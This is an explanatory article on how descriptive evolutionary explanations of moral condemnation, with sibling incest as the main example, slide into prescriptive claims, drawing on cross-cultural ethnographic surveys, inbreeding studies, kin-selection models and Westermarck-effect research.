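# Descriptive and prescriptive evolutionary ethics: how explaining what societies condemn turns into saying what is wrong

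## The two projects and the step between them

Evolutionary ethics is the study of how the theory of evolution bears on morality. The name covers two projects. Descriptive evolutionary ethics uses evolutionary theory to explain moral judgements, feelings and norms, such as resentment of cheats, without judging whether they are correct. Prescriptive evolutionary ethics, which some writers call normative, uses the theory to support or undermine claims about what is right or wrong. For example, a pamphleteer might argue that the state should leave markets alone because competition produced our species.

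Incest is a common example. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics*, Doris Schroeder notes that almost all human cultures believe incest to be wrong, and suggests that this belief may have given a survival advantage to the groups that held it. This is a claim about a belief and its causes. She contrasts it with the kind of standard a prescriptive theory would defend, that an action is good if it increases the long-term capacity for survival and bad if it decreases it. Anyone who accepts that standard can judge incest directly from facts about survival.

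The descriptive project covers more than single taboos. William FitzPatrick's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, lists what the project tries to explain, including the general human capacity to make moral judgements, feelings such as guilt and resentment, the particular judgements people tend to make, and the systems of norms that societies tend to have. Explaining one of these does not automatically explain the others. Natural selection might have produced the capacity for moral judgement while leaving people to work out the content by reasoning, much as they do in physics. Or the capacity might be a side effect of intelligence, while old emotional dispositions shape much of what people condemn.

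Prescriptive arguments can undermine moral views as well as support them. FitzPatrick's examples include appeals to evolution to defend free-market capitalism and male-dominated societies. They also include the argument that common descent with other animals removes a traditional support for the special dignity of human beings, the belief that God created them separately.

A third project, evolutionary metaethics, is the study of what evolution implies about the nature of morality, for example whether moral judgements state facts or only express attitudes, and whether objective moral truths exist. It matters for the relation between the descriptive and prescriptive projects mainly when someone argues that the evolutionary origin of a moral belief discredits it.

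### Two senses of "morality"

Much of the confusion between explaining and prescribing arises because both projects use the word "morality", but in different senses. In the empirical sense, as FitzPatrick calls it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word refers to the facts that people make moral judgements, feel sympathy, guilt and blame, and have intuitions about fairness and violence. In the normative sense, it refers to how we ought to live. The question of whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers uses the normative sense. A complete survey of what people believe would not answer it, and the right answer might belong to a code that no society has yet adopted.

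Bernard Gert and Joshua Gert make a similar distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*. Their descriptive sense covers codes of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts. FitzPatrick's empirical sense is a little broader because it also includes capacities and feelings. The Gerts doubt that a single definition of morality will suit every discussion.

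Both senses can occur in one sentence without contradiction: "The morality of ancient Rome permitted slavery, and slavery was immoral." A historian can check the first half against Roman law and letters, but those sources cannot confirm the second half, which is a moral judgement about what the Romans did. The question of whether morality is relative also has two senses. An anthropologist who asks it wants to know how far moral codes differ from place to place, while a philosopher may want to know whether what is right differs too. What is right could be the same everywhere even if every moral code were different.

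The phrase "the evolution of morality" fits only the empirical sense. Judgements, feelings and codes have histories, and a scientist can look for their causes. But the two senses are still connected. FitzPatrick points out that if there are moral truths and people can grasp them, people may have come to believe slavery was wrong partly because they saw that it was. So a biologist who claims to have explained all moral belief by natural selection has taken a side in a philosophical dispute, perhaps without noticing.

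A society's condemnation of an act is part of morality in the empirical sense. Condemning an act involves more than avoiding it. Someone who feels no desire for a brother or sister will avoid incest, but condemning incest means judging it wrong, even when strangers do it and the person judging is unaffected.

### Fitness, selection, adaptation and by-product

Natural selection requires that individuals differ in some trait, that offspring tend to inherit the difference, and that individuals with one variant leave more offspring than those with another. Even a small difference in the number of offspring can make a rare trait common. If individuals with a trait raise eleven offspring for every ten that others raise, and the offspring reliably inherit the trait, the ratio of individuals with it to those without it grows by a tenth each generation. A trait that began in one individual in a hundred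 will then have reached just over half the population after fifty generations. If individuals with the trait leave fewer offspring than others, it becomes rarer, and biologists say that selection acts against it. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to customs and beliefs, counting imitators instead of offspring. On this account, a norm can spread by cultural selection without any genetic change.

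Fitness is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations, which can differ from its health and strength. In *Evolution, Society, and Ethics*, the philosopher of biology Christine Clavien gives the example of the peacock, whose long feathers are a great handicap but were favoured by selection because they attract mates. Inclusive fitness adds an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. If an animal gives up one offspring and this lets a full sister raise three more, it loses 1 and gains 3 × ½ = 1.5, so selection can favour the sacrifice. Biologists use this reasoning to explain why a bee dies stinging an intruder at the nest, where the other workers are its sisters. They call the sting altruistic because of its effects on fitness and make no claim about the bee's motives.

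Fitness is relative to an environment. Thick fur and a taste for seal helped polar bears on sea ice but may hinder them as the ice melts. A trait or an act is maladaptive if it lowers fitness in a stated environment, which does not make it harmful, irrational or wrong. Selection can only favour the best of the variants that exist, so its results can be imperfect, as Clavien notes of the panda's clumsy thumb.

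An adaptation is a trait that evolved by natural selection because of its effects. A by-product is a trait that evolved as a side effect of another trait. Bones, for example, are white because of the minerals that harden them. Selection favoured the hardness, and the colour had no benefit. Calling a trait an adaptation does not imply that it is good. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill the cubs they find there, and this tendency is probably an adaptation.

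According to Clavien, most evolutionary ethicists hold that the moral sense is itself an adaptation, which spread because it helped people live and cooperate in groups. Others think it is a by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes, such as language and the ability to understand other minds. Evolution still explains much about morality on the by-product view. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, whom Clavien places in this second group, think that moral activity rests on several evolved psychological systems, and that innate tendencies such as disgust at incest supply the content of some norms.

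### From Darwin to Wilson

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level. He reasoned that desires such as hunger pass quickly and leave faint memories, while the social instincts are always present, so an animal that could remember its past would feel dissatisfied whenever it had let a passing desire override them. Language would then let the community express its wishes, and habit would strengthen obedience to them. The content of conscience would depend on the animal's way of life, so people reared like hive-bees would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". All of this is explanation, but in the first edition Darwin also defined the general good as the means of rearing the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health, and moved towards using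 it as the test of morality.

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer went much further, and by 1879 he was equating the best conduct with the most evolved conduct, which he expected to find in permanently peaceful societies whose members help one another. He had also opposed aid to the weak and is now best known as a Social Darwinist, though Clavien observes that he would not have accepted the cult of force that others later based on such ideas.

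In *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture given at Oxford in 1893, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's ally, agreed that moral feelings had evolved but objected that immoral ones had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He suggested that "evolution of ethics" would usually be a better name for the subject that writers called the "ethics of evolution".

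In 1975 the Harvard entomologist Edward O. Wilson revived the subject in *Sociobiology*, a survey of the biological basis of social behaviour. He asked scientists and humanists to consider whether it was time for ethics to be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized" (quoted in Schroeder's entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). That October he warned newspaper readers against the "dangerous trap" of concluding that what is, should be. Wilson (1975), in *For Sociobiology*, quoted this warning in reply to critics who had accused him of defending the status quo. The next year Wilson (1976), in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*, wrote that science could now approach "the very origin and meaning of human values". Explaining the origin of values is descriptive work, but whether explaining their meaning is too depends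 on what Wilson meant by "meaning".

### Six statements about sibling incest

Six statements about sex between brother and sister lead from a report about one society to a demand on everyone:

1. Society S condemns sibling incest.
2. Nearly all societies condemn sibling incest.
3. The condemnation evolved because sibling incest lowered fitness.
4. Sibling incest is maladaptive.
5. Sibling incest is wrong.
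6. People ought to prevent sibling incest.

Researchers can test statements 1 to 4 by observation, some more easily than others. An anthropologist can find out whether the members of S condemn incest by asking them and watching how they treat offenders. Testing statement 2 requires the same information from a well-chosen sample of societies, and the word "nearly" allows for exceptions.

Statement 3 is harder to establish because it is about causes in a past that nobody recorded. Clavien concedes that accounts of how morality as a whole began are highly speculative and may never be properly testable. A hypothesis about one taboo is easier to test, because it predicts whom people will feel averse to and under what conditions, and researchers can check those predictions in living people. The hypothesis still needs more support than statement 2 provides, since nearly universal condemnation could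 have come about in other ways. For instance, people everywhere could have noticed the same bad results and drawn the same conclusion.

To test statement 4, a researcher would specify an environment and compare the number and survival of sibling couples' children there with those of other couples' children. Statement 3 concerns the conditions under which the condemnation evolved, while statement 4, if it is about today, concerns present conditions. These may differ, so one statement can be true and the other false. Wilson's example of a trait whose effects may have changed is a tendency to make war on competing groups, which may have been an advantage to Neolithic people but could now lead to "global suicide". Statement 4 is also about the act of incest, whereas statement 3 is about other people's disapproval of it, so the act might lower fitness even if the disapproval had a different source.

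Statements 5 and 6 are normative claims, so someone who doubts them will want moral reasons rather than evidence about what people believe or how many children they have. David Hume in the eighteenth century and G. E. Moore in the early twentieth gave the best-known arguments that factual statements alone cannot establish normative claims. Statement 6 is a stronger claim than statement 5. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend, but few think bystanders have a duty to prevent it. To get from "wrong" to "ought to prevent", one has to say who should act, by what means, and whether the harm avoided is worth the intrusion.

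Someone can accept the first four statements but reject statement 5 because they think consenting adults who will have no children do nothing wrong. Another person can think the evolutionary explanation in statement 3 is mistaken and still believe sibling incest is wrong because it so often involves coercion within a family.

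## How claims about what societies condemn are measured and tested

The claim that nearly all societies condemn sibling incest depends on a sample of societies and a rule for what counts as condemnation. For a long time, writers on moral diversity had neither and argued from examples. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is slighted and condemned by some society. David Hume held in 1751 that people in every nation and era esteem qualities such as courage and fidelity.

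In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a modern version of Hume's claim on written records of 60 societies by ethnographers, researchers who live among a people and describe its way of life. The study is mainly about moral approval, and its coding scheme has no entry for incest. But the paper describes each step in enough detail for readers to judge which conclusions the results support.

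### Seven kinds of cooperation

The theory they tested, morality-as-cooperation, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. The list of problems comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a zero-sum game, one side can gain only what the other loses. Cooperation is possible in non-zero-sum games, where both sides can gain or avoid a shared loss.

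Three of the seven kinds of cooperation are familiar forms of helping. Relatives share genes, so selection can favour helping them. Members of a group gain by settling on the same plan, and loyalty and local conventions help them do so. Two people who trade favours both benefit, but each is tempted to take without giving back. One remedy is to help only those who return help.

The remaining four settle conflicts, though deferring to a superior, for example, is less obviously a form of cooperation. Suppose two animals want the same food, worth 4 units to either, and the loser of a fight loses 10 units through injury. If each has an even chance of winning, a fight is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 10 = −3 to each. If they display their strength and the weaker one withdraws, the stronger gets 4 and the weaker 0, so both do better than by fighting. On this theory, people admire bravery because it displays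 strength, and respect for superiors because it lets the weaker side withdraw. Rivals can also avoid a fight by dividing what they want or by leaving it with whoever had it first. The theory traces fairness to the first of these solutions and property rights to the second.

Curry and colleagues predict that people in every culture will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good wherever they arise, and that no culture will regard any of them as morally bad. Societies may still rank the seven differently. Curry and colleagues also allow for exceptions when one form of cooperation defeats a larger one. For example, people may condemn the loyalty of thieves who help each other rob a bank.

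### From ethnographies to 962 observations

The 60 societies come from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies with a subject index to individual paragraphs. The archive already had a random sample of 60 well-documented societies, stratified by region. It holds at least 1,200 pages on each, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. By using this existing sample, the researchers avoided picking societies that suited their hypothesis. They also reduced Galton's problem, which is that societies may have copied a norm from each other or inherited it from a common ancestor, so counting them as separate cases exaggerates the evidence.

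The team collected the paragraphs that the archive indexes under "Ethics" or "Norms" and searched for more by keyword. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs, about 607,000 words, from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. For each paragraph, coders decided whether it gave evidence that people regarded any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They took words such as "virtuous" or "duty" as signs of approval, and words such as "sin" or "shameful" as signs of disapproval. They also counted a behaviour as approved if people thought it wrong to omit it.

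Curry and Mullins each coded all the paragraphs, then compared results and kept 1,426 as relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded those 1,426. The two sets of codes agreed on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions, or 87 per cent. This figure overstates the reliability of the coding, because most paragraphs don't mention most of the behaviours, and two people who often answer "no evidence" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall kappa was 0.58, usually classed as moderate.

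| Behaviour | Coders' agreement (kappa) | Approving observations | Disapproving observations | Societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 0.52 | 214 | 0 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 0.47 | 127 | 0 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 0.66 | 151 | 0 | 43 (72%) |
| Being brave | 0.65 | 101 | 0 | 32 (53%) |
| Respecting superiors | 0.56 | 133 | 0 | 35 (58%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 0.14 | 17 | 0 | 9 (15%) |
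| Respecting property | 0.75 | 218 | 1 | 54 (90%) |

Agreement was poor for dividing disputed resources because the third coder had included sharing in general, while the category was meant to cover only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The three coders discussed their discrepancies until they agreed on everything. They had disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval at all. No coder had seen disapproval where another saw approval, so the low kappas cast more doubt on the number of cases than on whether those cases showed approval or disapproval.

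The 761 paragraphs yielded 962 observations, of which 961 were approving. The coders found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, and no value turned up in all 60 societies. The paper attributes much of the gap to thin records, and societies with more paragraphs did tend to show more of the values (a correlation of 0.43). That explanation is plausible, but if a society's ethnographers never mention fair division, the study has not shown that the society approves of it.

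The lack of counter-examples is also stronger evidence for some behaviours than for others. If one society in five condemned respect for property, a random sample of 54 societies would miss all of them less than once in 100,000 draws. If the same proportion condemned dividing disputed resources, a random sample of nine would miss all of them about 13 per cent of the time.

### What would have counted against the theory

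A society that plainly condemned one of the seven behaviours, with no rival form of cooperation at stake, would have contradicted the prediction. If Locke was right, such societies should not be hard to find, so there was a real risk that the prediction would fail.

However, allowing for rival forms of cooperation makes the test easier to pass. The one disapproving observation comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom, according to an ethnographer, "to steal openly from others is admirable" because it shows dominance. Curry and colleagues suggest that the Chuuk in this case put another cooperative trait, the display of strength, above respect for property, and note that seven other paragraphs record Chuuk approval of respecting property. Their explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after seeing the case. Because there are seven kinds of cooperation, a rival will often be available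 to explain an exception. A stricter test would specify in advance which conflicts excuse one.

The selection of passages may also have favoured the prediction. The archive's description of its "Ethics" heading gives loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of virtue, and cowardice and the flouting of kinship obligations as examples of wrongdoing. An indexer who followed it would more readily notice paragraphs that fit the theory. The keywords listed in Curry and colleagues' supplement sometimes favour the theory too. They searched for "respect" and "fealty" but not "servile" to find passages on deference, and for "courage" and "coward" but not "reckless" to find passages on bravery. Other search terms, such as "nepotism" and "immoral", could have brought up unfavourable passages.

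Some of the 961 observations may also record an ethnographer's choice of words rather than a society's approval. The instructions allowed coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, but "loyalty" is already a word of praise in English, and another observer might have called the same conduct clannish. Harvey Whitehouse points out in a University of Oxford press release, *Seven moral rules found all around the world* (2019), that the ethnographers worked before the theory existed and independently of it. They therefore did not write to confirm it, though they may still have shared a liking for the same virtues.

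### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to the rest of the archive with a computer program that counts words. They listed English terms for virtue and vice in each of the seven areas, starting with experts' suggestions and adding related terms from a database of word meanings. The heroism list includes "gallant", and the list of family vices includes "deadbeat dad" and "incest". The program calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that belonged to each area. They ran it on 9,653 paragraphs indexed under "Ethics", about 1.6 million words, covering the original 60 societies and 196 others.

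The percentages differed little between the original societies and the new ones, or between regions of the world. To test the model behind them, the team used it to predict the human coders' decisions on 2,436 paragraphs from the first study. The predictions were right about 80 per cent of the time. For family values, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 94 per cent of the time, because the human coders had marked only 138 of the paragraphs. The model picked out 110 of those 138, along with 469 that the coders had not marked. Across the seven areas, kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.25. The model also predicted fairness in 58 per cent of the original 60 societies, while the human coders had found it in 15 per cent.

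In the 196 additional societies, the model's estimates ran from 43 per cent for fairness to 88 per cent for group loyalty. Alfano and colleagues accept that these estimates are too high. They argue that the error is probably about the same size in both sets, and that the seven values are therefore about as common in the new set as in the old.

The 2024 study is evidence that ethnographers of many more societies discuss the same topics when they write about ethics. It does not repeat the test of whether any society disapproves. The paper notes that its method gives the same score to "helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad".

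The passages they checked by eye are more informative on that point. Some describe admiration for daring thefts among Bedouin, Greek shepherds, Pashtuns and the people of Wogeo in Oceania. Another reports that the !Kung San of southern Africa place no value on fighting, have no ideal of honour and take healers as their heroes. Alfano and colleagues think such cases reflect conflicts between the seven values. That explanation fits the thefts, in which courage conflicts with property, but it fits the !Kung less well, because the passage describes a kind of bravery that they do not prize.

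### Praise for cooperation and the rest of morality

*Current Anthropology* published the 2019 paper with four comments, which are mostly about what the result shows about morality rather than how passages were selected and coded. A finding that every culture praises cooperation does not imply that everything cultures praise or condemn is about cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that the paper would also have to show that people do not moralise other kinds of behaviour, and he thinks they plainly do. He wrote that people everywhere care how others treat the dead, and that when a man is caught having sex with a pig, the outrage is hardly about his being a bad cooperator.

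Two other psychologists, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, pointed to moral rules that hinder cooperation. A ban on selling kidneys, for example, prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides. Smith and Kurzban think people support the ban because they regard the body as sacred. The philosopher David Wong added that moralities contain ideals of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire gracefully performed ritual partly for its beauty.

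The study could not have settled this dispute, because its coders looked only for the seven behaviours. The authors mention other moral matters that they found in the ethnographies but did not code, including honesty, chastity, hospitality and the conduct that gods and ancestors expect.

In their reply, Curry and colleagues agree that an area of morality unconnected with cooperation would count against the theory, but they expect many apparent examples to turn out to be cooperative. People may condemn infidelity because it breaks an exchange between spouses, and elopement because it defies elders. Hindus may protect cows because they see them as family or as a symbol of the group. These are hypotheses for later research, and some look testable. But Curry and colleagues find cooperative explanations of sexual morality under all seven headings, which makes it hard to imagine a sexual rule that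 would lack one. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab, the Oxford group continuing this work, still lists as an open question whether there is more to morality than cooperation.

Bloom also asked about people who reject one of the seven values, such as utilitarians who think relatives have no special claim on us, or anarchists who oppose deference. The authors answered that they had designed their survey to find such views and found none, so these people are probably outliers. The prediction is therefore about a society's prevailing view, which some members may not share.

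Broad categories can hide disagreement as well. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared payment. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other preferred equal shares. Both would count as approving of fairness. Almost all of the 60 societies approved of respecting property, but they differed over who could own what, and some allowed slavery.

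### Condemnation as distinct from praise

The 961 approving observations include both praise and condemnation. One source reports that the Amhara of Ethiopia consider it shameful to neglect kinship obligations, which the coding rules count as approval of helping kin. A passage that only admired a devoted brother would also count. But people can admire an act without condemning those who fail to do it, as many do when a soldier volunteers for a dangerous mission. The theory predicts that people will condemn cowardice, theft and disloyalty, but the published totals do not show how many societies did so.

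Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, read one ethnography for each of 131 mostly non-industrial societies and noted whether it discussed five kinds of offence. Adultery came up in 59 per cent, religious offences in 31 per cent, offences concerning food in 25 per cent, rape in 17 per cent and cowardice in war in 6.9 per cent. In the 60-society study, coders found approval of bravery in 53 per cent of societies. People may admire bravery more often than they condemn cowardice, but the two teams used different methods. Ethnographers may also have had more chances to write about marriage than about battle.

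These percentages do not measure the share of societies that condemn each offence, so they do not show that 83 per cent of societies tolerate rape. Garfield and colleagues found only one explicit statement that a type of punishment did not apply to an offence. Where an ethnographer recorded nothing about punishment for an offence, people may have tolerated the act, it may have been rare, or the ethnographer may not have asked.

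Punishment is also an imperfect sign of condemnation. On the Pacific island of Tikopia, people considered a wife's adultery very grave but left any response to her husband and his kin. People also often do what their society condemns. Garfield and colleagues cite a 1976 survey by Broude and Greene in which 53 of 116 societies condemned extramarital sex for both sexes, and another 50 condemned it only for women. It was common among men in 38 of the 55 societies with information on men's behaviour.

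The share of societies found to condemn incest depends heavily on what counts as evidence. According to Garfield and colleagues, every society has some kind of incest taboo, though the forbidden relatives vary. But the supplement by Curry and colleagues summarises a 1991 survey by Thornhill in which only 33 of 129 societies, or 26 per cent, explicitly prohibited incest. The two claims are compatible if many societies disapprove of incest without stating a rule, or if ethnographers left out rules they took for granted. Anyone who says that nearly all societies condemn sibling incest should therefore explain how they treated societies with no recorded rule against it.

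Researchers can also start with texts that condemn certain acts and derive moral categories from them. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* does this with lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment, and questions whether existing theories cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies.

### How the finding reached the public

In the University of Oxford press release, Curry summarized the result: "All agree that cooperating, promoting the common good, is the right thing to do." Curry is reporting what people think. Without the words "All agree that", the sentence would be a normative claim, which ethnography could not confirm.

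Even as a description, the sentence overstates the data. The study covered the recorded views of societies, and its authors accept that individuals may disagree with those views. "Promoting the common good" is also a generous description of what the coders counted. Their codebook includes avenging a relative's death, siding with one's family in a dispute and favouring members of one's own group, all of which can harm people outside the family or group.

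Curry opens his popular 2018 essay, *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World*, by asking what morality is and whether any moral values are universal, and announces that "thanks to science, we have the answers". He then lists the rules as commands, including "be brave" and "defer to authority". In the essay these are rules that societies accept, but a reader who saw only the list could not tell it from advice.

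Other writers changed the finding in different ways. Ritschel (2019), in *Seven morals followed around the world, according to researchers*, told readers of *The Independent* about rules "that most people follow". This is still a factual claim, but it describes what people do, while the study measured what they approve of. In Religion & Liberty Online's *The seven moral rules of cooperation that unite humanity*, Joe Carter wrote that the study "finds confirmation for the natural law", meaning unchanging moral principles that underlie all human conduct. Where the paper reports that cooperative behaviour had a "positive moral valence" in 961 cases, he wrote that it had "an intrinsic moral attractiveness". The technical phrase is easy to read this way because it sounds like a property of the behaviour rather than of people's opinions about it. The news site Quartz repeated Curry's sentence but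 also reported the Chuuk exception and some of Bloom's criticisms.

The paper's title has the same double meaning. "Is it good to cooperate?" can mean either whether people consider cooperation good or whether we ought to cooperate. A heading inside the paper is clearly about opinions, because it refers to what is "considered morally good in all cultures". The wording is less careful in the reply to Wong, who had argued that a worthwhile life involves more than cooperation. The reply is that separating cooperative from uncooperative goals lets us distinguish "morally good and morally bad ways of living". If "morally good" means what people call good, this is still description, although the theory's definition of morality makes that hard to tell. If it means what is good, cooperation has become a standard for judging how people live, and the 962 observations give no reason to adopt that standard.

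## How natural selection is used to explain condemnation

A survey can show that people condemn an act, but not why. To explain the condemnation by natural selection, a biologist has to explain why selection acted against the act and why it favoured people who condemn the act in others. Many writers explain only why selection acted against the act.

The harm an act does to the person who commits it does not explain why others object to it. Eating rotten meat lowers the eater's fitness, and selection has probably favoured disgust at it, yet few people think a neighbour who eats it has done wrong. A successful thief, by contrast, may raise more children than his victims do, but Curry and colleagues found that people approved of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies they studied.

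Avoiding incest protects a person's own future children, but condemning incest between strangers takes effort and may make enemies, and the children it might protect are not the condemner's own. Anyone who explains condemnation by natural selection therefore has to show either what the condemner gained or how the habit of condemning could have arisen without any gain.

The philosopher Cofnas (2020) notes in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?* that many scholars regard the taboo on sibling incest as one of the best examples of a moral norm with an evolutionary explanation, though he rejects the standard version of that explanation.

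### What inbreeding costs

Everyone carries some faulty genes. Many are recessive, meaning they do harm only when a child inherits the same faulty gene from both parents. Suppose a woman carries one copy of such a gene. The chance that she passes it to both her son and her daughter is ¼. If she does, a child they have together has a ¼ chance of inheriting two copies, so the overall risk is 1/16. If the daughter instead has a child with an unrelated man, and one man in a hundred carries the gene, the risk is ½ × 1/100 × ¼, or 1 in 800. The siblings' child is fifty times as likely to have the disorder the gene causes. Biologists call the loss of health and fertility in the children of close relatives inbreeding depression.

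Yengo, Wray and Visscher (2019), in *Extreme inbreeding in a European ancestry sample from the contemporary UK population*, measured this loss in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. Among 456,414 participants, they found 125 whose DNA suggested that their parents were close relatives, such as siblings, half-siblings, or parent and child. These people did clearly worse than others on seven of ten traits, including lung function, height and grip strength. They also estimated how the number of children people have falls as inbreeding increases. Their estimate implies that the child of a brother and sister would have about 31 per cent fewer children, with a plausible range of 20 to 40 per cent.

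That figure leaves out people who died young or were too ill to volunteer. Research on first cousins' children, who are a quarter as inbred as siblings' children, suggests that early deaths matter. *Consanguinity and reproductive health among Arabs* cites an analysis of more than 600,000 pregnancies and births that put the excess of deaths before reproductive age at 4.4 per cent among first cousins' children. *Mortality, morbidity and educational outcomes in children of consanguineous parents* describes a cohort of 13,727 children in Bradford, in which the odds of dying by the age of ten were 2.8 times as high for first cousins' children as for children of unrelated parents.

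Some of the harm might come from upbringing rather than genes. About 15 per cent of the 125 UK Biobank participants had been adopted, against 1.5 per cent of the comparison group. In *Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes*, Clark, Okada and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1.4 million people and found that inbreeding at the level of first cousins' children was associated with 55 per cent lower odds of having any children. If 80 people in 100 would otherwise have become parents, this reduction would leave about 64. To test whether upbringing explained the effects of inbreeding, they compared full siblings, who grow up in the same family but differ by chance in how inbred they are. They found that family circumstances accounted for little of the effect on most traits.

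### When selection favours incest

Selection may still favour incest despite these harms, because a child of siblings carries more of each parent's genes than another child would. The biologist Geoffrey Parker worked out the consequences in 1979, and *What Happens after Inbreeding Avoidance?* (Duthie and Reid, 2015) sets out his model step by step. Let *d* be the fraction of fitness that inbred offspring lose, so if *d* = 0.2, they have 80 per cent of the fitness of other offspring.

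A woman passes half her genes to each child, so a child with an unrelated man counts as ½ for her. If the father is her brother, half of the genes he passes on match hers by descent, which adds ¼ and brings the total to ¾. She gains from choosing her brother if

(1 − *d*) × ¾ > ½, which holds when *d* is below 1/3.

Her brother faces a different choice, because she can have the child without him. If he refuses and she finds an unrelated man, the child will be his niece or nephew and count as ¼ for him. He gains from having the child with her if

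(1 − *d*) × ¾ > ¼, which holds when *d* is below 2/3.

This assumes that he gives the child no care and loses no chance to have children with other women. If *d* is ½, the inbred child is worth ⅜ to each of them, which is less than the ½ an outbred child of hers would be worth to her but more than the ¼ it would be worth to him. Selection then favours the act for him and not for her, yet societies condemn it for both.

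The same arithmetic gives another threshold for the siblings' mother. A grandchild by her daughter and an unrelated man counts as ¼ for her, and a grandchild by her daughter and son counts as ½, so she gains from the siblings having children together if *d* is below ½. An unrelated neighbour has no genetic stake in the couple's children, whatever *d* is. So the model can help to explain why siblings avoid mating with each other, but it doesn't explain why the neighbour would disapprove.

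The British estimate of 31 per cent falls just below the sister's threshold. Only about four extra early deaths per hundred births would push the total loss above one third, and the figures for first cousins make an excess of that size likely. It is unknown whether the loss was similar in the small populations of the distant past.

The thresholds also depend on how much each parent invests and which other mates are available. *When Not to Avoid Inbreeding* (Kokko and Ots, 2006) takes into account the time that parents spend on each breeding attempt. In one example, mothers and fathers invest equally, and both sexes do better to avoid inbreeding once it reduces the offspring's fitness by more than about 10 per cent. This is probably closer to human life than a case in which the father invests nothing. In other examples, mates are hard to find, and an animal does better to accept a relative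 even if inbreeding reduces the offspring's fitness by more than two thirds. Duthie and Reid drop the assumption that a rejected sister finds an unrelated man. If her alternative is another brother, their formula implies that the first brother always does better by having the child himself, provided the child has some chance of surviving and reproducing.

Not all other species avoid incest either. In *Why don't all animals avoid inbreeding?*, Pike, Cornwallis and Griffin compared 41 species and note that in numerous cases animals do not avoid related mates. But active preferences for relatives seem to be very rare. Kokko and Ots find this puzzling because their model predicts that such preferences should sometimes occur.

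### Growing up together

Nobody can see relatedness directly, so an evolved aversion to incest has to respond to some sign of kinship. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together come to feel sexual indifference or aversion towards each other. Those children are usually siblings. To test this, researchers looked for unrelated children who had grown up like siblings.

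The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied families in China and Taiwan that adopted an infant girl and raised her as their son's future wife. In his records, these marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than others. The effect was clearest when the couple had lived together during the first three years of life, and it disappeared if the husband was at least nine years older. Fertility and divorce are only indirect signs of desire, and adopted brides may have had other reasons to be unhappy. But poverty or low status would not easily explain why the age gap mattered.

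The evidence from Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, is weaker than its fame suggests. Children there grew up eating, sleeping and showering in groups of about 15 unrelated children of the same age, and saw their parents for at most three hours a day. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher reported that they hardly ever married each other as adults. Supporters of Westermarck took this as a sign of sexual aversion, because they believed no rule kept the children apart. Cofnas describes later interviews by Shor and Simchai that cast doubt on both the aversion and the lack of a rule. A third of the former kibbutz children recalled strong attraction to at least one member of their group, another fifth recalled moderate attraction, and almost none reported aversion. Many also said their group had a norm against such romances.

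Westermarck also thought that the same aversion makes people condemn incest in others, a claim that critics dismissed for decades without testing it. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, tested it on 186 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student ranked 19 acts by other people from least to most wrong. The list included sex between a brother and sister, marriage between them, smoking cannabis and a husband killing his wife. The students also reported how long they had lived with each sibling. If people absorb their moral views only from the surrounding culture, the time they lived with siblings should not affect how wrong they judge incest to be.

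Among the 112 students with a sibling of the opposite sex, those who had lived with that sibling for longer up to the age of 18 tended to rank sibling incest more harshly. The correlation was 0.29 overall, 0.40 for men with sisters and 0.23 for women with brothers. Students who had lived with such a sibling ranked incest at 11.5 on average, compared with 9.4 for those who had not.

Lieberman and colleagues checked several other explanations:

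- **A traditional upbringing.** Stable, traditional families might keep children together longer and also teach stricter views. But years spent with a sibling of the same sex had no relation to the ranking (a correlation of 0.01).
- **Parents' attitudes to sex.** Allowing for these raised the correlation slightly, to 0.32.
- **Actual or believed kinship.** Relatedness predicted nothing further once the researchers had allowed for co-residence. Thirteen students had only step-siblings or adoptive siblings of the opposite sex, and among them the correlation was 0.61, though thirteen people are too few for a precise estimate.

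*Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement* describes later studies with similar results. In some, people who had seen their mother nurse a younger sibling also reacted more strongly to incest between others.

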